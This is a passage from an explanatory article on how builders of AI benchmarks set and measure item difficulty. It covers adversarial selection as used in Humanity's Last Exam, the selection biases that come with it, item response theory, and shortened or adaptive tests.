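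Deniz and colleagues aim to separate models rather than match a target mix, and their system gives most weight to items that about half of the models pass. It can reveal differences that don't show up on an easy benchmark. The largest Gemma 3 model was 8.3 percentage points less safe than the smallest on the new prompts. On the existing tests, where nearly every model scored close to 100%, the gap was 1.1 points.

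### Collecting new items to a target

Builders can also aim for a target mix of difficulty while they collect items. Mayo and colleagues suggest two ways to do this for images. Builders can gather many pictures, measure their difficulty and keep those that fit the target mix. Alternatively, they can measure difficulty during collection and change the method, such as the instructions to photographers, until it produces enough hard pictures.

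Measuring viewing times costs roughly a dollar per image. If one image in 20 is hard, finding 500 hard ones means testing about 10,000, at a cost of around $10,000. Mayo and colleagues see promise in using cheaper signals, computed from a neural network, to help choose which images to test, though the signals they computed are too inaccurate to replace the viewing test.

Mayo and colleagues warn that keeping only images whose labels annotators quickly agree on works against such efforts. Suppose that an annotator working quickly labels 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones correctly, and that an image is kept only if three annotators all label it correctly. About 86% of the easy images (0.95³) and 22% of the hard ones (0.60³) would remain. The filter would unintentionally turn a set that was half easy and half hard into one that is about 80% easy.

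Giving annotators more time would keep many of the hard pictures from being discarded, since people in the laboratory recognised nearly everything within ten seconds. Photographers who already know what the object is can also label it themselves, so that nobody has to recognise it from the picture.

Builders who draw on usage logs are tempted to do the opposite and remove easy items. *Trace2Eval* (2026) starts from about 20,000 sessions with coding agents in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved writing, changing or analysing code. It selects tasks so that the kinds of users and requests match this traffic, but excludes trivial edits and simple look-ups because these would not reveal differences between agents. Like WildBench, it can therefore resemble real use in content but be harder.

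An evaluation set can include extra hard items and still reflect the real mix of inputs if each hard item counts for less in the overall score. Surveys often do the same with small groups. *The Global Representativeness Index* describes a rule that makes each group's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its share of the population. If 5% of real requests are hard, a random set of 1,000 would contain about 50 hard ones. The square-root rule would include about 187 and give each a weight of 0.27. The evaluator would have nearly four times as many hard items to study, while the effective sample size for the overall score would fall only to about 890.

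### Selecting what current models fail

Many builders look for hard items more directly, by keeping those that the best models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this method because leading models already scored over 90% on tests such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that the models of the time could answer.

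*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. Expert reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500, with a separate private set to detect models that had memorized the public answers.

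The test was built to be at the limit of expert knowledge, and the best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Part of the initial difficulty came from the selection itself, and the *Nature* article describes the low scores as "partially by design". For example, suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions, with either a 90% or a 10% chance of success on each. The builder keeps the questions it fails, and the same model then tries them again.

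| Model's chance of success | Questions | Failed once and kept | Expected successes on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 80 | 72 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 90 (35%) |

The model scores 0% on the kept questions at first and 35% when retested, without having improved. Nearly a third of the "hard" questions are ones it usually gets right. Requiring two failures before keeping a question would lower the retest score from 35% to 14%.

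Choosing questions by how particular models perform on them also biases comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a pool of questions correctly, and which questions one gets right is independent of which the other does. If a builder keeps only the questions the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 60%, even though they did equally well on the full pool. Mayo and colleagues consider this a danger for any dataset whose builders use specific models to set its difficulty, so they prefer human measurements.

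Neither effect explains most of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam. If luck had put many easy questions into the set, the early models would have scored well on a second attempt, but they scored between 3% and 8%. The *Nature* article attributes these scores to random variation in the models' answers, and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Some questions may have exploited weaknesses of the 2024 models that soon disappeared in their successors. Developers have also had access to the public questions since their release. Still, a rise from 8% to 74% on questions that need graduate-level knowledge mainly reflects much more capable models.

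An evaluator with a target mix of difficulties can use such a test as a source of hard items, but not as the whole set. The difficulty levels are relative to the models used for filtering, so the items need to be measured again with other models, or at least with fresh attempts. The subjects are also far from those of ordinary requests, since 41% of the questions are mathematics.

*RankLLM* gives more credit for harder questions, which brings out differences between strong models. This weighting has a similar limitation, because the extra credit depends on how hard a question is and not on how often people ask something like it.

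### Shorter tests that keep the old mix

Evaluators also use difficulty to make benchmarks shorter. Item response theory shows how much an item reveals about a model of a given ability. In the two-parameter formula, this quantity, called *information*, is

information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of success. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information if the model has a 50% chance, but only 0.36 if it has a 90% chance. Most items in a large benchmark are far too easy or too hard for any one model and reveal little about it.

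A short test can be a fixed set of informative items or an *adaptive test*, which gives the model one item, updates the estimate of the model's ability, chooses the most informative remaining item and repeats. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested both approaches with 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. The study notes that two earlier tools, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, reduced general leaderboards to 1–3% of their questions.

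About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score on three of the safety benchmarks, which saves 97–99% of the cost. The errors were 18–34% smaller than with ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so an evaluator who can run 50 items may not need a statistical model to choose them.

Scores from these methods still represent the full benchmark's mix of items. An adaptive test gives strong models hard items and weak models easy ones, so both may pass about half, which makes raw pass rates a poor way to compare them. The safety study therefore converts the results into an estimated score on the full benchmark. In the 80/20 example, a short test that estimated this score perfectly would give model A its original 84%, and A would still lead B.

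Gutierrez and colleagues found that, for the largest models, the plain average over all the questions correlated only weakly with ArmoRM's helpfulness ratings (0.154), and the tinyBenchmarks subset did about as poorly (0.147). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* similarly cautions that a short test's ability to reproduce a safety benchmark is no evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

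An evaluator has to test both models on enough easy and hard items to see that A leads on the easy ones and B on the hard ones. In principle, the evaluator could instead use each model's estimated ability to predict its success at each difficulty and then average those predictions over the target mix, but the usual formulas cannot reproduce that reversal.

Sampling separately from each level of difficulty is more transparent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a company that did this for an AI agent in daily use. Its developers can choose between speed and accuracy by using fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions. The company preferred these to adaptive tests because fixed subsets let developers know the workload beforehand, run all the questions at once, and compare results on the same questions across versions of the agent. The subsets also worked for five other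 families of agents without new difficulty estimates. The paper still recommends running the full benchmark from time to time to check how far the subsets have drifted.

A developer who wants a different mix of difficulty levels could draw questions from each level in the target's proportions. The unweighted average score on that subset would then represent the target, provided that every level has enough questions.
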